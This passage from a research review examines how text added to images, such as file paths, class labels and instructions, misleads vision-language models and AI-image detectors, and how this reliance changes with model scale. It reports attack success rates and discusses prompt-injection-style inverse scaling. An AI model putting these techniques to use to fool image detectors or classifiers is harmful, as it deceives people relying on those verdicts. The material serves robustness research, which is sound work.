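The commercial models in the detector study, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, are newer than those in SCAM. On Ivy-Fake, GPT-5.4 recognised 97% of the real photographs but only 49% of the AI images, and Claude Sonnet 5 recognised 98% and 42%. The table gives both models' attack success rates on that dataset.

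| Added text | GPT-5.4, real to fake | GPT-5.4, fake to real | Sonnet 5, real to fake | Sonnet 5, fake to real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 6.7% | 3.9% | 8.9% | 6.9% |
| Class label | 32.9% | 45.2% | 61.0% | 37.2% |
| Instruction | 32.5% | 57.8% | 35.4% | 40.2% |
| File path | 79.5% | 17.4% | 97.4% | 13.8% |
| Logo | 41.4% | 46.0% | 30.8% | 31.8% |

A file path that suggests AI generation made Claude Sonnet 5 reject nearly every real photograph it had previously accepted. On GenImage, the file path made Sonnet 5 reject 95% of such photographs and GPT-5.4 reject 83%, but the class label and the instruction had much less effect on real photographs. A plain instruction changed GPT-5.4's answer on a third of the real photographs in Ivy-Fake and more than half of the AI images.

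These rates are much higher than the 3- and 8-point drops of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 on the sticky notes. The tasks differ, so the gap is not evidence that commercial models became more vulnerable between 2024 and 2026. The only earlier figure on the same task is from Levy and Liebmann. In 2024, they showed GPT-4o fake celebrity videos with a file path suggesting an authentic source and got an attack success rate of 6.6%. GPT-5.4's comparable rates are 17% and 26% on the two datasets, but these contain other kinds of images. None of the twelve generative models in the SCAM table appears in the detector study, so no one has measured the two tasks on the same system.

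### Weak pictures and plausible words

The most important difference between the two tasks is probably how much the picture reveals. Every model in the SCAM table easily recognises a clock, but it can be very hard to tell from the pixels whether an image is AI-generated, as the commercial models' results on AI images show. In the terms of the clock example, $m$ is small, so a modest shift $w$ is enough to change the verdict. This is consistent with high accuracy on real photographs, because a model that answers "real" unless it finds a reason not to will be right about nearly all of them, even with little evidence for each answer. A suspicious file path gives such a model a reason to change its answer.

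Printed text is also more relevant to judging where an image came from than to identifying an object. The word "taxi" on a note beside a clock has no bearing on what the object is, but a human investigator would consider a file path or an agency's logo when judging an image's origin, even though anyone can add one. Such text is partly relevant under the definition of a spurious cue. If language models get better at judging relevance as they grow, larger ones would discount the note and still credit the file path. That would reconcile the two sets of results, but it is a conjecture until someone runs both tests on one family of models.

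Lee and colleagues have some evidence that the models assess what a text claims. File paths implying AI generation were usually much more effective than paths claiming authenticity. In one example, a model read both kinds of path but accepted the first as evidence and dismissed the second as misleading. Two of the specialised detectors, Ivy-xDetector and Veritas++, showed the opposite pattern, so the tendency to distrust claims of authenticity comes from training and not from the task alone.

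They also tested the reverse, taking 100 images that each of those two detectors had misjudged and adding text that pointed to the correct answer. Instructions corrected 74% of Ivy-xDetector's errors, against 38% for random words, and class labels corrected 61% of Veritas++'s errors, against 15%. The text shifts the verdict in whichever direction it points, so an evaluation that used only correct labels would record the same reliance on text as an improvement in accuracy.

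## Measurements of other misleading cues as models scale

The usual claim is that as models grow, texture and background mislead them less and text misleads them more. Growing reliance on text would be unremarkable if larger models relied more on every misleading cue. Researchers have tested texture, background and several kinds of marks added to pictures, but mostly in separate studies with different models and measures.

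### Texture and shape

In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues introduced the cue-conflict test, which gives a classifier the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They made the pictures with style transfer, a technique that repaints one image in the texture of another. According to *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021), the set combines 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds with 48 textures to give 1,280 images. The usual score is shape bias,

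$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{S}{S+T}\times 100\%$$

where $S$ is the share of images that the model labels by shape and $T$ the share that it labels by texture. Answers that match neither cue drop out. A model with $S=30\%$ and $T=30\%$ has a shape bias of 50%. If its texture accuracy falls to 15%, its shape bias rises to 67%, although it recognises no more shapes than before.

*FlexiViT* (2022), which describes a vision transformer that works at many patch sizes, reports that larger patches give a higher shape bias, mainly because texture accuracy falls. The 2021 study also found that transformers with 32-pixel patches did better on shape than those with 16-pixel patches. Finer image detail therefore pushes a model toward texture, and it also usually makes a contrastive encoder easier to mislead with text on a sticky note.

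Early comparisons by parameter count found no trend. *Exploring Corruption Robustness* (2021) reports a shape bias of 26% for a ResNet-50 and 29% for a transformer with a fifth as many parameters. The highest score, 55%, came from a vision transformer with 304 million parameters, but shape bias was unrelated to size across all the models tested. In the other 2021 study, ResNets that Google had trained on 300 million labelled photographs did not rank by size on shape bias either, although they did on all the study's other robustness tests.

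The evidence for a trend comes from a much larger model, ViT-22B. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, trained it on about 4 billion labelled photographs and then fine-tuned it on ImageNet. One version reached a shape bias of 87%, the highest on record for a vision model at the time. Most models score 20% to 30%, and people score 96%. ViT-22B uses 14-pixel patches, so coarse image detail cannot explain the result. It has more parameters and more training images than most earlier models, and this result does not show how much each contributed.

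ViT-22B also learned from class labels, whereas CLIP learned from captions. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) reports that CLIP models have a higher shape bias than models trained on class labels, by 7% and 12% in the two network designs compared. This result compares types of training, so it doesn't show whether shape bias rises from a small CLIP encoder to a large one.

### Animals on unusual backgrounds

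*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024) directly compares how CLIP encoders of different sizes handle backgrounds. Wang, Lin and colleagues collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then classified the photographs with a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet class names. For each animal whose accuracy varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds, they put photographs with the highest-accuracy background in an easy group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in a hard group. The dataset, CounterAnimal, has 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The ViT-B/32 recognised 98% of polar bears on snow and 71% of those on grass.

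The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the easy group to the hard one. DFN is a collection that a trained filtering network selected from raw web data.

| Training data | B/32 | B/16 | L/14 | H/14 | g/14 | bigG/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 30.2 | 20.9 | 17.6 | | | |
| LAION-2B | 24.2 | 20.0 | 16.0 | 12.6 | 13.5 | 10.6 |
| OpenAI | 23.5 | 16.5 | 15.1 | | | |
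| DataComp | 22.2 | 16.1 | 9.4 | | | |
| DFN | | 14.4 | 10.2 | 9.4 | | |

Larger encoders have smaller drops in every row, apart from a small reversal at g/14. More data alone helps little. Going from LAION-400M to LAION-2B lowers the drop by 0.9 points for B/16 and 1.6 for L/14. Better-filtered data helps more. Replacing LAION-2B with DataComp lowers the drop by 3.9 points for B/16 and 6.6 for L/14. DataComp's filter has the opposite effect on sticky notes, where B/16 and L/14 have slightly larger drops than when trained on LAION-2B.

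Wang and colleagues used the mistakes of one small encoder, a B/32, to decide which backgrounds counted as hard, so that encoder has the largest drop in the table. They therefore left B/32 and LAION-400M out of their comparisons by scale, but the bias may also affect the remaining encoders. A bigG presumably shares fewer mistakes with the B/32 than a B/16 does, so the drop would shrink with size even if reliance on backgrounds stayed the same.

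Larger encoders also recognise the animals better on any background. The LAION-2B B/16 is correct on 73.2% of the easy photographs and 53.2% of the hard ones, and bigG on 87.6% and 77.0%. One way to allow for this is to compare the odds of a correct answer. With $E$ for accuracy on the easy group and $H$ for accuracy on the hard one,

$$\text{odds ratio}=\frac{E/(1-E)}{H/(1-H)}$$

This ratio is 2.4 for both B/16 and g/14, and 2.1 for bigG. Among OpenAI's encoders it rises from 2.1 for B/16 to 2.5 for L/14, although the drop in points gets slightly smaller. By this measure, the background influences the large encoders nearly as much as the small ones, but the right animal has a larger lead. Wang and colleagues found that their conclusions still held when they used "effective robustness", which compares a model's hard-group accuracy with the value predicted from its easy-group accuracy. So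 an unusual background reduces a larger encoder's accuracy less, but it is less certain that the encoder gives the background less weight.

Classifiers trained only on ImageNet lose less accuracy on this set than most CLIP encoders do. ViT-B/16 loses 10.0 points and the larger ViT-L/16 loses 11.1, but among ResNets the drop shrinks with depth, from 18.3 points for ResNet-18 to 13.6 for ResNet-101. The gap with CLIP is partly due to the dataset's design, because Wang and colleagues chose backgrounds that mislead a CLIP model.

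They also proved that training on captions does not by itself prevent reliance on backgrounds. In their simplified model, each picture has one feature for the object and one for the background, and the background matches the object in nearly all training pairs. Suppose the background feature is twice as strong as the object feature, and the standard deviation is 1 for the object feature and 0.5 for the background feature. For large datasets, their formulas then give at least 98% accuracy on pictures where the background matches and an error rate of at least 65% where it conflicts. The theorem assumes ample network capacity, so it explains why a CLIP model would use backgrounds but does not predict how this reliance changes with model size.

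### Taking the background away

Removing the background did not close the gap in CounterAnimal for two models, which suggests the background did not cause all of it. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, used a segmentation model to cut out the objects in each photograph, placed them on grey and cropped the picture around them. They then classified the cut-out that gave the true class the highest probability. The gap stayed at about 10 points for an L/14 trained on DataComp and about 6 points for an H/14 trained on DFN.

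Reliance on backgrounds therefore cannot explain the whole gap in these two encoders. The animals themselves may look different in the two groups. For example, a vulture in the sky is flying, while one in a tree has its wings folded. Both encoders are large and learned from filtered data, so the result is compatible with strong encoders relying very little on backgrounds. It also makes a drop in CounterAnimal accuracy an uncertain measure of that reliance.

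Backgrounds can still mislead large encoders. Waterbirds, a set of cut-out birds pasted onto land or water scenes, has no such differences in pose. On its worst combination of bird and background, OpenAI's L/14 scored 83.6%, which rose to 96.7% when Rubinstein and colleagues removed the background with hand-checked masks. Choosing the cut-out by true class may favour the model, but on Waterbirds that method gave nearly the same score, 96.0%.

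Training on more image-text pairs did not stop CLIP from relying on the background in Waterbirds either. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million pairs, recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land. CLIPpy, a modified CLIP trained on 12 million pairs, was less sensitive to the background, though its training method also differed.

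*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) raises a broader objection to CounterAnimal, which is that a model can lose accuracy for reasons unrelated to the background and can also be right because of it. In one photograph, for example, CLIP identified a water ouzel by the surrounding water. The study therefore proposes a dataset with controlled variants of each picture and a method for locating the regions an encoder uses, and applies both to 18 CLIP models.

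### Red circles

People often draw a red circle on a picture to direct attention to something. Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2023), in *What does CLIP know about a red circle?*, tested whether CLIP responds to this convention. For each labelled body part in a set of bird photographs, they made a copy of the photograph with a small red circle around that part. CLIP then had to match the copies to the names of the parts. Random guessing would get 8.2% right.

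| Encoder | OpenAI's data | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 19.1% | 19.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 22.2% | |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.9% | 33.9% |
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 58.2% | |
| ViT-H/14 | | 45.0% |
| ViT-g/14 | | 44.2% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | | 50.4% |

The ability to use the circle clearly grows with scale, mostly between B/16 and L/14, unlike the vulnerability to sticky notes. A larger model is not enough without more data. In CLIP models trained on only 15 million pairs with a fixed patch size of 16, raising the image encoder from 22 to 303 million parameters improved the score from 11.4% to 15.0%. The 15 million pairs are part of OpenAI's training data, and Shtedritski and colleagues searched 6 million of them for hand-drawn marks. They trained a detector, inspected its 10,000 highest-scoring pictures and found 70 with marks, or about 0.001% of the 6 million. The true share could be higher, since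 they did not inspect the rest.

This test resembles a reading test, because following the circle is correct. To see whether the circle also misleads, they had the encoders label synthetic faces and photographs of people from a list of neutral, positive and criminal descriptions, such as "thief". Circles made criminal labels more common in all four vision transformers, perhaps because news outlets circle suspects. For the photographs, the increase was 24 points for B/32, 32 for B/16, 26 for L/14 and 18 for the 336-pixel L/14. For the synthetic faces, it was 15, 13, 10 and 17 points, respectively. In a ResNet of intermediate size, criminal labels rose by 4 points for the photographs and fell by 5 for the faces.

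Larger encoders are steadily better at using circles, but the effect of a misleading circle does not grow steadily with size. As with text, a model can get better at using a cue without becoming more biased by it. The evidence is limited because all five encoders come from OpenAI and the test had no control mark, such as a circle in another colour.

### Logos and watermarks

Logos often contain words, so an effect attributed to logos may come from their text. To separate the two, Qraitem and colleagues extended their search for misleading web text to graphics with and without text. The most misleading graphics without text had a loose visual connection to the class, such as red-and-white designs for "Japan" and brown logos for "brown hair".

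Plain text misled the models most often, followed by graphics with text and then graphics without text. Combining text with a graphic brought the attack success rate close to 100% in some cases. The paper reports that larger encoders were more vulnerable to text, but it does not claim the same trend for graphics.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, compared training methods at one model size, ResNet-50. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Each model had a simple classifier on top that sorted photographs into eight kinds of truck.

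| Training | Original truck photographs | With a logo added to each |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR, no captions or labels | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Barlow Twins, no captions or labels | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Class labels | 83.8% | 83.2% |

Only CLIP lost more than a point of accuracy. The logo that CLIP had learned to associate with garbage trucks was textual, and switching off the parts of an early layer that respond most to text brought accuracy on images with the logo back to 85.0%. This supports treating the logo as a case of embedded text.

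The models trained without captions had a different weakness. When Kauffmann and colleagues kept only the fish photographs that also showed people, and rebalanced the classes, accuracy fell by 7.5 points for Barlow Twins and 3.6 for SimCLR, but by 2.7 for CLIP. The cue that misleads a model therefore depends on how it was trained. The study did not vary model size, so it provides no evidence about scale.

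How the effect of watermarks changes with model scale has received less attention. Qraitem and colleagues cite earlier work showing that many ImageNet pictures of cartons carry watermarks in Chinese characters, and that classifiers from ResNet-50 to large vision-language models associate these watermarks with the class "carton". The association appears in models of several sizes, but this does not show whether it strengthens with scale.

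### Where the contrast with text holds and where it fails

As parameters increase, the contrast is clearest between text and background. From B/16 to H/14 on LAION-2B, the drop on unusual backgrounds shrinks from 20.0 to 12.6 points, while the drop from handwritten notes grows from 29.6 to 36.3. The pattern does not continue to the largest model, bigG, which has a smaller drop than H/14 on both tests. Between OpenAI's B/16 and L/14, neither drop changes by more than 1.5 points.

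Reliance on texture contrasts with reliance on text only in very large models trained on labels. The contrast doesn't hold for image detail, since smaller patches usually strengthen both. The red circle also fits the contrast poorly, because larger encoders are better at responding to the mark, just as they are better at reading.

*From What to How* (2025) tested embedded text alongside other misleading cues in the same encoders. The researchers searched for features that contribute unexpectedly to CLIP's predictions and found over 220 failures, including embedded text, misleading visual associations and ambiguous labels such as "crane". They then measured how often an encoder scores a true picture of a class above a distractor. Larger CLIP models did better overall, both on these distractors and on pictures of unrelated classes. CLIP did markedly worse on embedded text and ambiguous labels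 than on other misleading cues. The overall improvement does not show that larger models did better on embedded text, and some of it reflects better recognition in general.

The drops on different tests are not directly comparable. The sticky-note test compares the same photograph with and without the word, and the encoder chooses between two labels. CounterAnimal compares different photographs and offers 1,000 labels. Its makers also selected backgrounds that caused mistakes, whereas the notes carry unrelated words that were not selected for their effect on a model. Shape bias is a ratio, not a drop.

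Even within one dataset, the size of an accuracy drop can mislead. LLaVA 1.5 loses 10.0 points on CounterAnimal when it chooses among 20 labels, close to the 9.4 points lost by the L/14 trained on DataComp. But LLaVA starts from an accuracy of 40% and loses a quarter of its correct answers, while the L/14 starts from 89% and loses about a tenth. The table therefore compares only the direction of change and includes handwritten notes for reference.

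| Cue | Measure | Kind of scale that varied | Change as scale increases | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | Shape bias on cue-conflict pictures | Parameters and training images together | Weaker in ViT-22B, no trend in smaller models | Moderate, but from models trained on class labels |
| Texture | Shape bias on cue-conflict pictures | Image detail (smaller patches) | Stronger | Moderate, with two studies in agreement |
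| Background | Drop from usual to unusual backgrounds | Parameters | Smaller drop, with little change in the odds ratio | Moderate, since a small CLIP encoder selected the photographs |
| Background | Drop from usual to unusual backgrounds | Number of training samples | Almost no change | Weak, from two encoder sizes |
| Red circle as a pointer | Matching circled body parts to names | Parameters, image detail and training samples | Stronger | Good for the overall trend, but the causes are mixed |
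| Red circle as a misleading mark | Increase in criminal labels | Parameters and image detail | No steady change | Weak, from one family and no control mark |
| Graphics without text | Rate of switching to the target class | Parameters and image detail | No reported trend | Weak, from three encoders |
| Logo containing text | Drop after adding a logo | None | Unknown | None on scale |
| Handwritten word | Drop after adding a note | Parameters | Larger up to H/14 or g/14, then smaller at bigG | Moderate, with some exceptions between families |

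## Explanations for growing reliance on text

Any explanation of the trends has to fit three measurements. Sticky notes do not affect encoders that have trained on only 128 million samples. Among the LAION-2B encoders, the accuracy drop from notes grows between B/16 and H/14, while the drop from unusual backgrounds shrinks. At bigG, the largest size, the drop from notes is smaller than at H/14. Most research on possible causes uses small networks and artificial data, so its relevance to large image-text encoders is usually inferred.

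### Reading lowers the contrastive loss

The contrastive objective rewards reading even after an encoder has learned to recognise objects. Suppose a batch of 32,768 pairs is spread evenly over 1,000 classes, such as cows, bottles and clocks. If the image vector records only the class, about 33 captions in the batch fit each picture equally well. The encoder can do no better than give each of them a probability of 1/33, so the loss cannot fall below

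$$\ln\frac{32{,}768}{1{,}000}\approx\ln 33\approx 3.5\ \text{nats}$$

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. Random guessing has a loss of 10.4 nats, so recognising the class removes 6.9 of them. Recognising it more reliably cannot remove the rest. But if the picture shows a bottle with a product name on it, and only one caption contains that name, reading the name can bring the loss close to zero.

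Better recognition may explain why models rely more on text and less on background as they scale. Grass helps an encoder guess that a picture shows a cow. Once the image vector records the cow, the grass does little to help choose among 33 captions about cows, unless a caption mentions it. But a printed name stays useful because it distinguishes one member of the class from another.

The average benefit of reading depends on how often captions repeat words printed in the image, which happens in about a third of LAION-2B pairs. If the repeated words always identified the correct caption, reading would reduce the loss by 3.5 nats on those pairs, or about 1.2 nats averaged over all pairs. This estimate is too high because a common word such as "sale" fits many captions.

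The toy case makes three further predictions:

- Each doubling of the batch raises the 3.5-nat floor by 0.7 nats, so larger batches should reward reading more. Large batches are not necessary, however. Lin and colleagues used batches of 4,096 and 8,192 in their controlled runs, and their encoders still learned to match printed words.
- Finer recognition should make reading less valuable. An encoder that could distinguish 10,000 classes would face a floor of only about 1.2 nats. This could contribute to the smaller drop at bigG.
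- The sigmoid loss should reward reading too. If an encoder can give each of 33 candidates only a 1-in-33 chance of being the match, the loss per picture is $\ln 33+32\ln(33/32)$, or about 4.5 nats. The toy case therefore gives no reason for SigLIP's smaller drops, which may come from its training data.

Selecting training pairs by their CLIP score favours parrot captions, which repeat text visible in the image. This filtering made a ViT-B/16 much easier to mislead with typographic attacks, which is consistent with the idea that such captions increase a model's reliance on text.

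Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, directly tested the incentive to rely on text. They gave each picture in two captioned datasets a unique number and added its digits to both the top of the picture and its captions. They then fine-tuned CLIP on these pairs and trained a smaller model, VSE++, from scratch. With the digits present at test time, both models matched pictures and captions perfectly. Without them, VSE++ scored zero because it had learned only to match the digits, and CLIP did worse than it had before fine-tuning.

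The control experiments are consistent with the calculation. When the digits appeared only in the pictures or only in the captions, and so could not help with matching, CLIP's score did not fall. Adding the same number to every pair also had no effect. When the numbers were drawn at random from $2^n$ possible values, the models depended more on the digits as $n$ grew. In the toy case, $n=5$ would be almost enough to distinguish the 33 remaining candidates.

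Bleeker and colleagues also tried two changes to the training objective. One added a loss that required each caption's vector to retain enough information to reconstruct the caption's meaning. The other disturbed the features the model was currently using to tell pairs apart. Both reduced the dependence on digits but did not remove it.

These experiments exaggerate the situation on the web. Every training pair had a unique, clearly legible number, whereas about half of LAION-2B's pictures contain no text. An encoder trained on web data still has to recognise objects, which CLIP can do.

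### Reading appears later than object recognition

The digits in Bleeker's experiment were easy to recognise, but text in web pictures is small, varied and often blurred. *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models* (2025) tracked ViT-B/16 encoders during training runs of 256 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion DataComp samples. In all three runs, reading ability and a preference for pictures of printed words appeared abruptly at around 200 million samples, when zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was about 40%.

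This fits the sticky-note results, because the DataComp encoders that ignored the notes had stopped training before the 200-million mark. Lin and colleagues report ImageNet accuracies of 17.6% and 45.9% for two unfiltered DataComp encoders, one below the 40% threshold and one above it. Only the more accurate encoder was vulnerable to the notes.

Radford and colleagues noticed early in CLIP's development that it was beginning to read, and its reading seemed to improve steadily over the course of the project. Because such a project involves many training runs, its reading could still have changed abruptly within each run.

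The toy case gives one reason why models learn to read late. Recognising the class lowers the loss by 6.9 nats on every picture. Reading without recognising any object would lower it by at most 10.4 nats on a third of the pictures, or 3.5 on average. If training first picks up whatever lowers the average loss most, models learn to recognise objects before they learn to read. The other reason is that reading is harder to learn, which researchers have studied separately.

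#### How predictive a cue is and how easy it is to extract

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the right label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. A network may rely on a less predictive cue if that cue is much more available.

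They built artificial datasets in which each example contained two cues, a core cue that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right no more often. They made the shortcut more available by amplifying it, or multiplying its contribution to the input by a constant. Some use of a correlated cue is reasonable, so they compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier. Networks with a nonlinear hidden layer preferred the amplified shortcut when both cues were equally reliable and, with enough amplification, even when the shortcut was less reliable.

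For a wide network with one hidden layer, the team derived an approximate rule. The network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the cue's amplification and $\mu$ its strength. A cue's predictivity is $\Phi(\mu)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function, so a cue that is right 90% of the time has $\mu\approx1.28$, and one that is right 85% of the time has $\mu\approx1.04$. The network is therefore more sensitive to the less reliable cue if that cue's amplification is more than about 1.24 times the other's.

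An object's size in the image has a similar effect. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images that contained a circle and a square, whose colours carried the two cues. The network relied more on the larger shape's colour even when it was the less reliable cue. On Waterbirds, making the birds larger or removing the colour or parts of the background improved identification of birds on misleading backgrounds.

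A background is an easy cue for a network to extract because it fills much of the image. A printed name covers a few patches, and the network must recognise the letters and their order before it can use the name. But the name predicts the caption much better than the background does. If larger encoders, longer training or smaller patches make difficult cues easier to extract, ease of extraction should matter less and predictive value more, so models would shift from relying on backgrounds to relying on words.

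Two results complicate this account:

- In Hermann's experiments, deeper networks had a stronger preference for the available cue. If that carried over to image-text encoders, larger ones would rely more on backgrounds, yet they lose less accuracy on unusual ones. The experiments used small networks and only 3,200 training examples, so they may not carry over.
- Availability and predictivity are hard to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that the measured availability of a cue rose as the cue became more strongly correlated with the right label.

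#### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to prefer simple functions, which exists even before training, according to *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025). In a 2020 experiment, Shah and colleagues joined pictures of a handwritten digit and a vehicle side by side. A 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that every network they trained based its answers entirely on the digit. Larger networks, regularisation and training on adversarial examples did not change this.

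In that experiment, the written character is the simple cue and the object is the complex one. Telling a 0 from a 1 takes much less visual detail than recognising thousands of words in photographs, so models trained on web data may learn to use text late only because its vocabulary is large and its letters are small. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* also reports that the strongest components of the trained networks do respond to the vehicles, so a network can learn a feature that has no visible effect on its answers. Something similar seems to happen in typographic attacks, since changing the wording of the labels can recover the correct object from the same image vector.

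*Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should study how models change during training, reviews evidence that networks first learn differences between class averages, then correlations between pairs of inputs, and only later more complex statistics. Other work finds that they learn smooth, large-scale patterns before fine detail. Both findings would fit a model that learns to use backgrounds early and letters late. The review cautions, however, that networks may learn frequent patterns first, and that frequent patterns in nature happen to be simple. Each printed word is rare in web pictures, so rarity could also explain why reading comes late. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because Materzyńska and colleagues found that CLIP can match nonsense strings it had most likely never seen. The encoder must therefore have learned something about letters, which are common.

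#### When a harder cue becomes worth learning

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turned these ideas into a prediction about the amount of training data. They treat learning as compression. A cue has a fixed cost $L$, the number of bits needed to describe a model that uses it, and a cost $D$ per training example, the extra bits needed to encode each label because the model's predictions are imperfect. With $N$ examples, the best model minimises $L+ND$. A simple cue wins while $N$ is small, and a complex but more accurate one takes over at

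$$N^*=\frac{L_{\text{complex}}-L_{\text{simple}}}{D_{\text{simple}}-D_{\text{complex}}}$$

For example, suppose using the background takes 1,000 bits and leaves an excess of 0.5 bits per picture, while reading takes a million bits and leaves an excess of 0.1. Reading becomes the better choice at about 2.5 million pictures. These numbers are invented, but they show how a more predictive cue can have no influence when the dataset is small and a strong influence when it is large.

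The team tested the theory on pictures of handwritten digits, which a network had to classify as smaller or larger than 5. They gave the networks three cues:

- the digit's shape, which determined the answer
- its colour, a simple cue that usually agreed with the answer
- a watermark at the edge of the picture, which was highly predictive but took one of many random patterns that the network had to memorise

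As the training set grew, networks switched from relying on colour to relying on shape in one set of experiments, and from shape to watermarks in another. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Larger collections of watermark patterns delayed the switch to watermarks, as the theory predicts.

The watermark resembles embedded text in that it is small and complex and correlates with the answer during training without determining it. By analogy, more training data should first make an encoder rely less on backgrounds and later make it rely more on words. The DataComp encoders fit the second half of this prediction, since they became vulnerable to notes as their training data grew. The first half has little support, because moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B barely lowered the background drop. The theory concerns the amount of training data, so it does not directly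 predict the effect of adding parameters to an encoder while the data stays fixed.

### Web pictures rarely set the word against the object

An encoder can learn to discount misleading words only from pictures in which the text contradicts the object shown. Text in web pictures usually matches the picture or is unrelated to it. For example, few pictures show a clock with "taxi" written next to it and have a caption about the clock.

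Choosing the word can be a reasonable response to such data. Suppose that, in the training data, the word "taxi" in a picture multiplies the odds of a caption about taxis rather than clocks by 1,000, while a visible clock multiplies the odds of a caption about clocks rather than taxis by 200. If the two pieces of evidence are independent and the two captions are otherwise equally common, the odds are 5 to 1 in favour of "taxi". At a scale factor of 100, these ratios correspond to a word shift $w$ of about 0.07 and an object lead $m$ of about 0.05. The evidence isn't independent, because people sometimes label things jokingly or wrongly, but an encoder could learn this only from pictures where the word and the object conflict.

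Learning to resolve conflicts between a picture's text and the rest of the picture would reduce the training loss very little. If one pair in 1,000 contained a conflict, and each conflict added 3 nats to the loss, resolving all of them would reduce the average loss by 0.003 nats per picture. In the toy case, reading the text reduces it by about 400 times as much.

Lin and colleagues show examples of training images in which text lowers the match between image and caption, such as a watermark or the name "EMILY" on a bag. In some collections, most of the text in images is unhelpful. MMC4, for example, places web images within longer documents. Of its images, 50.2% contain text, but on average only 2.9% of the words in the assigned passage appear in the image. However, learning to ignore a name on a bag may not prepare an encoder to ignore a false label, because the name does not identify the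 bag as something else.

If this explanation is right, training an encoder on pictures that conflict with the text in them should make it less vulnerable. Ilharco and colleagues confirmed this in a weight-mixing experiment, in which they fine-tuned CLIP on pictures with wrong class names written on them. Bleeker and colleagues likewise found that models ignored digits that never helped them match pictures to captions.

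The scarcity of conflicts also means that nothing in training discourages reliance on text, so this reliance should grow as long as reading improves and level off when the encoder can read nearly all legible words. Of the five encoders with published reading scores, only bigG clearly departs from this pattern.

### Large models may learn when text is relevant

Language models sometimes get worse at a task as they grow and then recover at still larger sizes. If image models do the same, mainly those of intermediate size would be vulnerable to misleading words.

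For *Inverse Scaling* (2023), McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. They suggest that this can happen when a hard task resembles an easier one, which they call a distractor task. For instance, when asked which animal a beagle is *not*, small models answer at random. Larger models can identify a beagle as a dog but miss the negation, so they confidently choose "dog". A still larger model might handle the negation as well, so its accuracy would rise again.

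In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested the same 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. As the models got larger, accuracy fell and then rose on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on four. They too suggest that the largest models can ignore the distractor task, but call this speculative and did not test it. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest on some of the six U-shaped tasks.

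Small encoders can already recognise the object in a typographic attack but cannot read the misleading note, so their accuracy starts high. Small language models, by contrast, start near chance on the negated question.

A closer parallel is McKenzie's "prompt injection" task, in which a language model must repeat or capitalise sentences without following any instructions in them. The smallest models could not do this. Performance improved with training compute up to about $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, then declined as larger models began to follow the embedded instructions. In both cases, a model first learns the intended task and then develops a second ability that interferes with it.

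This parallel gives less reason to expect that larger models will recover. Prompt injection was among the four tasks on which PaLM kept getting worse with size. McKenzie and colleagues expected larger models to keep doing worse on this kind of task because language model training does not separate instructions from other text, although they suggested that special markers could help. Generative vision-language models have a similar problem because the language model receives the picture and the question in one sequence.

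If recovery occurs, the accuracy drop should rise and then fall as models grow. The SCAM results for contrastive encoders and the Gemma 3 results both follow this pattern. But judging relevance can't explain the smaller drop at bigG, because a contrastive encoder computes the image vector without information about the task. Generative models could in principle judge relevance, and LLaVA and Gemma 3 become much harder to mislead at their largest sizes. However, the Qwen3.5 models become easier to mislead with printed verdicts between 4 and 9 billion parameters, and show no clear recovery at 27 billion.

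Wei and colleagues also found that adding a single worked example to the prompt changed the results on the four tasks where performance had kept getting worse as models grew. The trend became either flat or U-shaped. Adding written reasoning to the example usually improved accuracy further in models with at least 8 billion parameters. In the study of AI-image detectors, reasoning usually made misleading text more effective. One difference is that Wei's examples demonstrated how to reason about the intended task, while the detectors and the warning sentence in the SCAM experiment included no such demonstration.

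### The word may be a legitimate answer

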